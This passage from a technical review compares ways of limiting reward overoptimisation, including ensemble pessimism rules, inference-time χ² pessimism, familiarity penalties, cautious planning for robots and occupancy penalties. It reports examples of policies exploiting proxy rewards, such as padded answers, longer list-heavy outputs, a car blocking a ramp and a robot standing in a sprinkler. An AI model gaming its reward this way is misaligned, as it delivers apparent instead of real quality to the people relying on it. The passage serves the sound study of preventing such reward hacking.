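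The number of labels needed depends on how developers collect them. If they label 1,000 randomly drawn responses and reweight them as HedgeTune does, most of the weight falls on a few top-ranked responses when n is large. The estimate for best-of-12 is about as precise as an average of 160 labels, compared with 20 labels for best-of-100 and two for best-of-1,000. If gold rewards at the same proxy rank have a standard deviation of one, the standard errors are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.71.

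Proxy scores are easy to produce, so developers can make better use of the same 1,000 labels by running the search at five values of n and labelling 200 of the selected outputs at each. The standard error is then about 0.07 at every value. That is small enough to detect a fall of 0.3 between two budgets, but not the difference of 0.05 between 147 and 1,400 candidates on the worked curve. Small calibration sets are therefore useful mainly for avoiding large mistakes.

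Developers could use those labels to train the reward model instead, but the benefit would be small if the dataset is already large. If the peak is proportional to √log M, setting aside 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons lowers it by about 0.04%. Annotators would compare each selected output with an ordinary one, which gives a win rate instead of a numerical gold reward. Developers would also need new labels whenever they changed the reward model or the reference policy, since either change can move the peak.

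Published experiments use far more gold scores than any developer could collect from people. Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total. At one minute per judgement, human annotators would need 168,000 hours. Their results show what developers could achieve if they knew almost exactly where the gold score peaks.

Karwowski and colleagues propose collecting more information about the gold reward only when the stopping rule would otherwise end training. The improved estimate tightens the bound on the angle, so training can continue. In the two-dimensional example, a developer who starts with a bound of 60 degrees must tighten it to 50 degrees to follow the first edge and to 20 degrees to follow the second. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the gold reward if the estimates can become arbitrarily accurate,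 but they do not test it or calculate how many labels it would need.

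## What pessimism about uncertain rewards costs

Pessimism changes the score a developer optimises, whereas a KL penalty or an early stop limits how far they optimise it. Any loss from pessimism therefore needs a different baseline. For an ensemble, a natural one is the gold reward from optimising the plain average of the same reward models' scores.

### Three rules for combining reward models

Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining several reward models' scores for an output into one score. The mean rule averages the scores. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The variance rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their average, where the developer chooses λ. The mean rule is not pessimistic, because one model that greatly overrates an output can raise the average enough for that output to be chosen.

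Suppose eight of ten reward models score an output 2 and two score it −1, while a rival output gets 1 from all ten. The disputed output has a mean of 1.4, so the mean rule selects it. Its worst-case score is −1, and its variance is 1.44, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 0.68. The rival scores 1 under both pessimistic rules, so both select it. If the eight models are right, this choice loses 1 unit of gold reward, and if the two are right, it saves 2.

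Pessimism therefore breaks even when the eight models are right two times in three. If they are right 80% of the time, as their share of the vote suggests, the disputed output is worth 1.4 on average and choosing the rival loses 0.4. The argument for pessimism is the winner's curse. Optimisation searches for high scores, so the disputed outputs it finds are more likely than usual to be ones that most of the models overrate.

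The rules also need scores on a common scale, but Bradley–Terry training allows all of a reward model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a constant, which can differ between models. If one model's scores were all 10 points lower than the others', the worst-case rule would use only that model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

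### A formula that contains all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one expression,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the score and E is the average over the reward models. They derive it by imagining an adversary who can give some reward models more weight than others. The adversary wants to make the weighted average score as low as possible, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the new weights and the original equal ones. In the example with β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two sceptical models from 20% to 83%. The weighted average falls to −0.50, the adversary pays 0.93, and the sum is 0.43.

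| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

The formula approaches the mean when β is large, because the adversary can hardly change the weights, and approaches the worst case as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The eight-to-two split is far from normal, so the two columns differ. At β = 2, the variance rule selects the disputed output, while the exact formula selects the rival. At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far lower than any of the ten models gives.

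Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. With five models, the estimated variance already has a relative error of about 71%, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. They also propose using the KL penalty coefficient as β, so that the developer does not have to tune λ.

That default can be extremely pessimistic. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which implies λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1 in their published measurements of disagreement during training. With β = 0.01, the exact formula gives the disputed output −0.98, almost the worst case. Hahami and colleagues tie the two coefficients together for simplicity and accept that they can differ. They also suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for ensembles whose disagreement does not match their real uncertainty.

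The mathematics does not determine whether a developer should be pessimistic at all. The same paper derives an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], for a developer who takes the reward models' uncertainty at face value and does not worry about exploitation. This formula scores the disputed output at 1.79, which is above the mean. The paper contains no experiments, so the evidence on which rule works best comes from earlier studies.

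### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in their replication of the gold-reward experiment. Each ensemble had five reward models, which they trained from the same pretrained model on the same 46,000 prompts. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They agreed with 60–75% of held-out labels.

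In best-of-n with noiseless labels, all three rules raised the gold reward at 12,500 candidates by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75%. The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation in either case. The mean rule overoptimised only with the noisy labels, so pessimism helped more than averaging only in that case.

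These percentages compare results at the largest budget, where a single reward model may already be well past its peak. Part of the gain comes from avoiding a loss that a developer with one reward model could also have avoided by drawing fewer candidates. The comparison does not show how much pessimism raises or lowers the best gold reward available.

In PPO, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing the final gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues therefore claim that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimisation "at no performance cost".

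Coste and colleagues' claim is reasonable for their setup. In the main comparison they gave each method its best KL coefficient and averaged three runs, and the pessimistic ensembles matched or beat a single reward model at every coefficient they tried. But the sweep over coefficients used one run per setting, all the runs ended after a fixed number of steps, and the results appear only as graphs of final or running gold reward, so a small loss in performance would be hard to see. They also warn that the worst-case rule can lower performance because it is so conservative.

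Their measurements of disagreement show how pessimism helps. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. Optimising the mean moved the policy towards outputs on which the models disagreed. However, the labels to reverse were chosen at random, so different models could fit them differently. Human annotators also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and every model in an ensemble can learn those.

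### Separating averaging from pessimism

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, and their results let us separate the benefit of averaging from the effect of pessimism. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and size. Some of their ensembles combined five reward models built on different pretrained models, and others combined five built on the same one.

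The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on the two tasks with human preferences. But they chose quite different outputs in best-of-n. When two of the largest reward models each chose from 64 candidate summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

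The table gives the share of prompts on which the selected output beat an ordinary one, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue. Each ensemble has five reward models with different pretraining. The judge is a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean of five | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
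| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging. In five of the six rows, both pessimistic rules do worse than the mean. The largest loss is in dialogue with the largest reward models, where taking the lowest score loses 2.4 percentage points, about two thirds of the ensemble's gain over a single model. Pessimism helps only with the smallest reward models on summaries, by up to one point. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that random variation between reward models is a bigger problem in that case.

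These losses may be overstated because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. It probably shares some of their errors, so its scores may not reflect harm that pessimism prevents. Scores from a separate judge, a prompted language model not trained on this data, showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, pessimism made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with several KL coefficients for both tasks and all three reward model sizes. With the best coefficient for each rule, subtracting a standard deviation from the mean of five reward models changed the judge's average reward by between −0.05 and +0.09 compared with using the mean alone. For comparison, with the largest reward models, using the mean instead of a single model raised the best reward by 0.33 in dialogue and 0.64 in summaries.

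Pessimism also did not make the KL coefficient matter less. With the smallest reward models in dialogue, halving the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's reward from 1.70 to 0.64 under the pessimistic rule, and from 1.75 to 1.22 under the mean. A small penalty was not enough here, even though the ensembles had more varied members than those of Coste and colleagues. The two studies' coefficients are not comparable, since they depend on the scale of the rewards.

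### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. If all ten reward models in the earlier example wrongly score an output 2, the variance is zero, and the mean, the worst case and the exact formula all give 2. A pessimistic objective can then favour a bad output that all ten models overrate over a good one that two models score low.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. In the human comparisons for dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain an error but also less informative. The same thing happened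 when they optimised against each member of the ensemble individually.

The researchers ran these tests with the mean rule, so they did not directly measure whether a pessimistic rule would have reduced the problem. Such a rule would have had little disagreement to penalise. They explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well for borderline cases like those in the training data, but underestimate it for outputs far from that data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such outputs.

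This helps explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues generated their labels with a gold model, so the only human biases the ensemble could share were any that the gold model had learned. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining usually did better than those with shared pretraining, but even their members made the same list and length errors. The claim that pessimism does not reduce performance therefore holds for one synthetic setup but does not extend to human preferences, for which pessimism gave incomplete protection and sometimes lowered the win rate.

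### Pessimism when choosing among candidates

Pessimism can be applied without an ensemble. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the χ² penalty when a model selects an answer instead of during training. Its algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws n candidates and uses rejection sampling, accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. It sets these probabilities so that the accepted answers follow the policy that maximises proxy reward minus a χ² penalty.

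That policy multiplies the reference probability of an answer with score r by (r − c)/β. Answers that score below c get a probability of zero, and c is set so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows only linearly with the score, and drawing more candidates does not change it.

The earlier example with three answers shows how the pessimistic policy differs from best-of-n. The reference policy gives an excellent answer 5% of the time and a padded one 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 2 and 3, although the padded answer's gold reward is −2. The gold reward of best-of-n peaks at 0.69 with 22 candidates, falls to −0.54 with 100, and approaches −2 as n grows, because a larger sample almost always contains a padded answer. With β = 0.13, the best value in this example, the pessimistic policy gives the excellent answer 77% of the time and the padded one 23%. Its gold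 reward levels off at 1.08 with enough candidates.

If the padded answer really deserved its score of 3, the same policy would have a gold reward of 2.23. Best-of-100 would reach 2.63, and its reward would approach 3 with larger samples. The pessimistic policy cannot benefit from extra candidates because it limits how much more common any answer can become, even when the reward model is right.

Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm is close to the best possible in the worst case. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error, ε², over answers from the reference policy, and the rarity of the wanted answers by the coverage coefficient C from the χPO theorem. When C is at least 16, every selection algorithm has some case where its gold reward is at least ¼√(C · ε²) below the wanted policy's. In the three-answer example, C is 20 for the excellent answer and ε² is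 0.25, so no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below 0.56 for every problem with those values.

With a suitable β, InferenceTimePessimism matches this limit up to a constant factor. Best-of-n can do so only under a stricter condition on the reference policy and with a well-chosen n. Huang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm's performance does not eventually decline as n grows, so the developer does not need to find the best n but still has to choose β.

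The guarantee covers the worst reward model with a given mean squared error. Real reward models may make less harmful mistakes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative because mean squared error is not always the tightest measure. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their algorithm avoided the decline. They report only "several instances" in which it beat best-of-n's peak accuracy.

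### The charge that this is too cautious

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call InferenceTimePessimism "overly conservative in practice", though Block also co-wrote the paper on that method. They argue that a penalty on the whole distribution treats all unusual answers alike, including good answers that the reward model scores correctly. The three-answer example shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how much real models lose.

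Yu and colleagues give little empirical evidence for this criticism. They point out that Huang and colleagues' algorithm rarely beats best-of-n with the ideal number of candidates. That limits the algorithm's benefit, but it is not a loss of accuracy if the algorithm matches this peak without knowing the right n. The algorithm is too cautious only if its accuracy stays below the peak. Yu and colleagues also compare the methods on GSM8K, but they report the results only in a graph, and their account of the comparison does not give the strength of the χ² penalty. A weaker penalty might have done better. The criticism is plausible in theory, but these results do not show how large the loss is or whether tuning would remove it.

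### A penalty on unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues propose penalising each answer separately. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers. They train it on at most 5,000 answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions, with no human labels. If the predictor makes a large error on a new answer, that answer is probably unlike the training answers, so the method lowers its score.

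The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations with AI assistants. They drew up to 512 candidates per question. The table lists the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at n = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers a range of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
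|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and reduced the decline after it from 7.7 points to 1.5. The paper reports relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but the larger figure compares the new method's peak with the plain reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13.4% in relative terms.

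The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. Their formula subtracts λ times the penalty from the reward, but they describe λ = 1 as using the penalty alone, so λ appears to be the penalty's share of the combined score. As λ rose from 0 to 0.8, peak accuracy increased from 78.9% to 82.1%, and accuracy at n = 512 increased from 71.2% to 81.0%. At λ = 1, the two accuracies fell slightly, to 81.3% and 79.8%. The 0.8-point drop in peak accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance.

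A cruder penalty, whose predictor learned to reproduce the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, lowered peak accuracy more. Peak accuracy fell steadily from 78.9% without the penalty to 77.0% with the penalty alone, while accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% to as much as 74.9%. The penalty reduced the damage from optimising too far, but a developer who knew the best n would have done better without it.

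The predictor should also not be too accurate. Larger predictors had about half the training error of the small ones but gave a lower peak accuracy, 80.3–80.4% compared with 81.5–82.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so their errors no longer distinguished those answers from familiar ones.

### A weak reward model makes caution look cheap

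On all three tasks, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than choosing the answer with the highest reward. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, it also worked better than combining the two criteria. Even on GSM8K, the best setting in the sweep gave the reward model only a fifth of the weight. The reward model's scores were evidently a poor guide to correctness. On BigBench-Hard, the highest-reward answer was correct in fewer than 2% of cases at n = 512.

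A penalty that lowers such scores loses little because the scores contain little useful information. A more accurate reward model would give high scores to some unfamiliar answers because they are correct, and the same penalty would then reject good answers. The researchers chose the OpenAssistant model because it did better than two newer reward models of similar size, which also became less accurate at large n. Their main results do not show how much the penalty would reduce performance with a reward model that is good at mathematics.

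Part of the gain may come from the format of the answers. The prompt asks the model to put its final answer after a particular marker, and the appendices show that the reward model often gives high scores to answers that omit the marker. The penalty lowers those scores. Yu and colleagues write that most answers to easy questions are correct but not all follow the format. A simple check for the marker might therefore produce some of the same improvement, but they do not report testing one.

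Format is only part of the explanation. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer left out the marker, but it also contained an arithmetic error.

The researchers also prove that their method beats best-of-n in a simplified setting. They assume that true quality depends only on familiar features, and that the reward model scores these correctly but may be wrong about everything else. The method's shortfall from the best available candidate then becomes negligible relative to that candidate's reward as n grows. But the assumption excludes answers that are good because of unfamiliar features, which are the ones that pessimism wrongly rejects, so the theorem cannot show how much quality is lost to the penalty when such answers exist.

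### The cost in computing

Yu and colleagues' method requires two extra forward passes for each candidate, one through the predictor and one through the layers of the reward model that supply the features. They estimate that this takes about the same order of computation as scoring the candidate. The passes can run in parallel, and training the predictor takes a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

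An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to score each candidate as a single model. Coste and colleagues consider the compute needed to train an ensemble relatively small, because a developer can fine-tune several copies of an existing model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, however, the more effective ensembles needed five separately pretrained models, which take far more compute to produce.

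Some alternatives need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and finds that this reduces overoptimisation in PPO compared with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites research in which ensembles of small add-on modules resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles of scoring layers alone. Averaging the weights of several reward models leaves only one model to run. But models that share most of their network are more likely to share errors, and averaging the weights removes the disagreement between models that a pessimistic penalty could be based on.

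A developer could also use the computing for a larger reward model. In the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues, one 770-million-parameter reward model had a win rate of 79.2% on summaries, compared with at most 73.1% for an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models, which have more parameters in total. One 3-billion-parameter model reached 85.3%, compared with 85.0% for five 770-million-parameter models. In dialogue, the single 770-million-parameter model did slightly better than the five smaller models, at 75.9% to 75.2%, but the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the five 770-million-parameter models, at 77.9% to 79.2%.

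## Robotics and control tasks in which the true reward is known

Language experiments measure the capability lost to caution with a gold model or human judges, and errors in either distort the result. Simulated control avoids this problem because a program defines how well a robot does its task and computes the true return. This return is the total reward over an episode and serves as the gold reward. Researchers can also replace the reward model with the true reward, leaving every other setting unchanged, to find out how much improvement was available. They still measure the loss from caution against the best search with the same reward model.

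### Planning around a cloned policy

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that search for good actions while they operate. The search starts from a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour and corresponds to the reference policy. At every step, the planner takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 actions, makes 256 noisy copies of it and simulates each one. A reward model scores the simulated results. The planner then averages the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and executes the first action of the averaged plan.

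Each plan's weight is proportional to exp(score/λ), as in soft best-of-n, so a lower temperature λ means a harder search. If all plans have equal weights, the planner does not search. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. In the main experiments, the planner used the simulator's exact physics, so it could not fail by mispredicting how the robot would move.

They trained small reward models on three kinds of comparisons. For two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they used 2,000 pairs of clips labelled by crowdworkers, whose labels agreed with the true ranking 73% of the time for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, a program produced noisy labels that agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs. The two researchers also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs without knowing the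 true returns. They called 13–18% of these pairs ties and were right on about 97% of the rest.

### The best search strength in the worst case

For a given set of plans, the true gain from searching is the weighted average of their true returns minus the plain average. The predicted gain is the same difference in the reward model's scores. Let σ be the error spread, meaning the standard deviation across the plans of the score minus the true return. Let w be a plan's weight divided by the weight it would have if all plans counted equally, and let s be the square root of the average of (w − 1)². This s is the square root of the χ² divergence, without the factor of one half in Huang and colleagues' definition. Bakshi and Bose prove that

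|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ · s.

The difference between the two gains equals the average of (w − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, s and σ. An error that raises every plan's score equally does no harm because it leaves the weights unchanged.

A planner that knows only σ can therefore guarantee a gain of the predicted gain minus σ · s. The weights that maximise this guarantee are

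w = max(0, (score − c)/λ), with λ · s = σ,

where c is set so that the weights average one. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no search can guarantee a gain, and the best choice in the worst case is not to search.

Suppose the 256 scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The single highest-scoring plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but s is 16, so the guarantee is about −5. Averaging the 64 highest-scoring plans equally lowers the predicted gain to 1.3 and s to 1.7, so the guarantee rises to about 0.4. With the optimal weights, it is about 0.5.

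This protection reduces true return when the errors are harmless. If the errors are independent, normally distributed noise, the single best plan gains about 2.1 in true return on average, while the optimal cautious weights gain about 1.05.

### Results on the drawer task

To use the rule, a developer has to estimate the error spread. Disagreement within an ensemble of five reward models underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of plans proposed by the planner and count how many the reward model orders correctly. If it gets 75 right, a formula for normal distributions gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and true return, and an error spread of 0.71 times the spread of the scores. If it gets half right, the planner does not search under the rule. In most tests the correct order came from the true returns, which a real developer would not have.

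The table gives average true returns on the drawer task, with reward models trained on 500 synthetic labels.

| Method | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, run directly | 898 | 10 of 10 runs |
| Equal weights, no search | 852 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, reward model | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| Hard search, reward model | 504 | 11 of 20 |
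| Hard search, ensemble mean minus one standard deviation | 801 | 10 of 10 |
| Calibrated cautious rule | 840 | 50 of 50 |

The calibrated rule's return is 250 lower than that of hard search with the true reward, but caution accounts for very little of this gap. With this reward model, return fell as soon as the planner began to search, so it peaked at 852, with no search. Caution therefore lowers the rule's return by about 12, or 1%, from that peak. The rule also does worse than the cloned policy, mostly because averaging noisy plans lowers return by 46 before any search begins.

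The comparison with hard search at 504 slightly overstates the rule's benefit, because the rule uses the average score of five reward models. Hard search on the same five-model average reached 611 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, so about a third of the apparent improvement comes from averaging the models. On plate-slide, the rule reached 959, compared with 351 for hard search on the same average, but equal weights reached 1,051 and the cloned policy 1,111. On both tasks, a developer would have done better by not searching at all.

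### Tasks on which caution was expensive

The result was the opposite on window-open, where the return was 295 without search and 375 to 392 with hard search, whatever the number of labels. Bakshi and Bose report that the calibrated rule lost some of this gain. A planner that did not search at all would score 80 to 97 lower than hard search, a loss of between a fifth and a quarter of hard search's return.

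A good search could improve the return much more on HalfCheetah. The cloned policy scored 412, and hard search with the true reward scored 980. With the crowdworkers' labels, gentle search reached 480 and hard search only 262. The calibrated rule reached 357, while another rule that adjusted the temperature automatically reached 521, so caution lowered the return by at least 164. That estimate is rough, since the calibrated rule's return had a standard deviation of 86 across five sets of calibration pairs. With only 100 pairs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, enough to change how hard the planner searches.

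On Hopper, even the true reward led to a lower score under hard search (396) than under gentle search (575). The robot usually fell over before the episode ended, and the planner's 20-step lookahead did not predict the fall. The automatic rule with a learned reward scored 569, and the calibrated rule scored 539. Hard search with the true reward is therefore not always an upper limit on performance, so researchers need to vary the search strength there too.

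Bakshi and Bose also compared the methods separately at each of 2,042 states. When the cautious rule was given the actual error spread, it did not lose true return at any state, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average, depending on the task and labels. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot chooses an action at every step of an episode, so it has many chances to reach such a state.

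The theorem does not cover everything that happens in an episode. On plate-slide with 500 labels, the plans that hard search selected had higher true returns over the next 20 steps than the average plan, but the return over the whole episode dropped to 436 because those plans led the robot into worse situations later.

### Accurate human labels and unsafe search

The reward model trained on the researchers' own drawer labels had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, 97%, but it was the worst one to search with. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs. At every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

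The trouble apparently came from the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person had found too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they removed 55 pairs at random, but the drawer never opened when they removed the 55 tied pairs instead. The planner chooses among 256 slightly different versions of one plan, so it needs a reward model that can order close alternatives. Accuracy on pairs with an obvious winner is a poor measure of that ability.

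Human rankings can also make the calibration unreliable. When one researcher ranked the 100 calibration pairs for a reward model trained on the same person's labels, the rule relied too heavily on the model, and only 5 of 10 runs opened the drawer. With the other researcher's rankings, the rule hardly searched and every run succeeded. Both researchers had marked about 70% of the pairs as ties. The remaining pairs were mostly easy, which made the reward model look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10.

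### Labels from the planner's own trajectories

Labelling clips from the planner's own runs helped more than any change to the search. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model for the drawer task on 250 synthetic comparisons, ran the planner with it, and used the other half of the 500-label budget on clips from those runs. Hard search then achieved a return of 834 instead of 504, though it still opened the drawer in only 8 of 10 runs. Subtracting a standard deviation from the ensemble's mean score raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs.

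This is 77 above the cloned policy, about 40% of the improvement possible with the true reward. Standard hard search did about as well with 2,000 ordinary labels, reaching 948. Ordinary labels were a less reliable remedy, however. On the drawer, Bakshi and Bose estimate that search begins to help at around 1,200 labels, but on plate-slide hard search still scored only 319 with 2,000.

The paper is a preprint, and most of its averages come from only 10 runs. The reward models are small networks, and the researchers tested the new-label method on a single task. The failure also appeared outside their main setup. A reward model that scored camera images had 87% held-out accuracy on the drawer task, but hard search against it succeeded in only 1 run of 10. When a learned simulation replaced the exact physics, hard search still did worse than gentle search on both tasks they tried. The evidence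 that search can exploit these reward models is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much a particular remedy reduces performance.

### Penalising unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also compared cautious optimisation with training on the true reward, but they trained policies instead of planning. They asked how to penalise distance from a reference policy when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step. Each action looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. This change barely affects a penalty on differences between the two policies' actions, but it does increase a penalty on differences between the states they visit.

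Laidlaw and colleagues therefore base their penalty on the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. They estimate the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures from the output of a second network, which they train to tell the policies' states and actions apart. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that answers a single prompt, but they differ when the environment responds to what the system does. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this difference to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

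Their theorem starts from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards on the states and actions of the reference policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

The proof uses the same inequality as Bakshi and Bose's, applied to states and actions instead of plans. The term √(1 − r²) is the spread of the proxy's error, so a more strongly correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty of the usual kind on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in every environment.

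The experiments covered four control tasks with hand-written proxies. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and in glucose control it prioritises the price of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty of each type. Higher is better, and rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

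| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the reference policy. In the traffic task, for example, the controlled car stopped permanently on the on-ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast but trapped the cars behind it. The occupancy penalty recovered 84% of the available gain in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task, while the action penalty recovered 73% and none, respectively. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty recovered only 21%. Some of that shortfall must come from the proxy, since it contains no information about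 political cost.

In the tomato task, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues made the reference policy by training on the true reward and adding random actions 10% of the time, so staying close to it probably guided training towards a good solution. As with Hopper, training on the true reward did not find the best attainable result.

#### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

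The full results show that, in the traffic task, too strong a penalty did much less harm than too weak a one. The best χ² penalty on occupancy gave a true reward of −1.15. A penalty five times as strong gave −1.85, which was still better than the reference policy but lost about 60% of the gain over it. A penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35.

In glucose control, penalties that were too weak or too strong both reduced the true reward. The best penalty gave −47.5, one a quarter as strong gave −93.3, and one five times as strong gave −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, a very strong penalty should reproduce the reference policy, so the shortfall probably comes from the training process, which relies on an estimated divergence, rather than from staying close to the reference policy.

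Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strengths, so the table shows results for optimally tuned penalties. In three of the four tasks, the best χ² penalty on occupancy was 0.2 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The theorem gives a penalty that weak only when the correlation is about 0.98. At a correlation of 0.6 it gives 0.8, which is four times as strong. A developer who set the penalty by the worst-case guarantee could easily give up gains available in practice.

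Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the earlier theorem's guarantee is too weak. They derive the exact worst case over all true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation and a χ² divergence of 1.1, their formula guarantees a true gain of 0.35, compared with 0.27 from the earlier theorem. They report that policies trained on this worst-case objective have better worst-case returns in all five of their environments. The developer has to choose r, and a low value gives more protection but makes less use of the proxy.

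### Accuracy on what the optimiser will produce

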